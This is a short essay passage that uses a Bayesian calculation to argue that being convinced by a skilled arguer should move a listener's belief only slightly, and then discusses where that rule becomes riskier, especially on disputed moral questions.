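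The reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If a skilled arguer could convince him nine times in ten whether it was true or false, then feeling convinced should leave him at 10 per cent. If the arguer could convince him nine times in ten when it was true but only six times in ten when it was false, he should move to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

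A better arguer therefore deserves less movement from the listener, unless his skill depends on being right.

Alexander did not want everybody to follow this rule all the time, because someone has to take new ideas seriously to find out which are true. The rule is riskier in ethics than in ancient history. A reader who ignores Velikovsky can rely on what historians agree about, but on a disputed moral question he has only his existing views, which depend a good deal on where and when he grew up. A slaveholder who heard a strong argument against slavery could have sincerely replied that clever people can make anything sound right.
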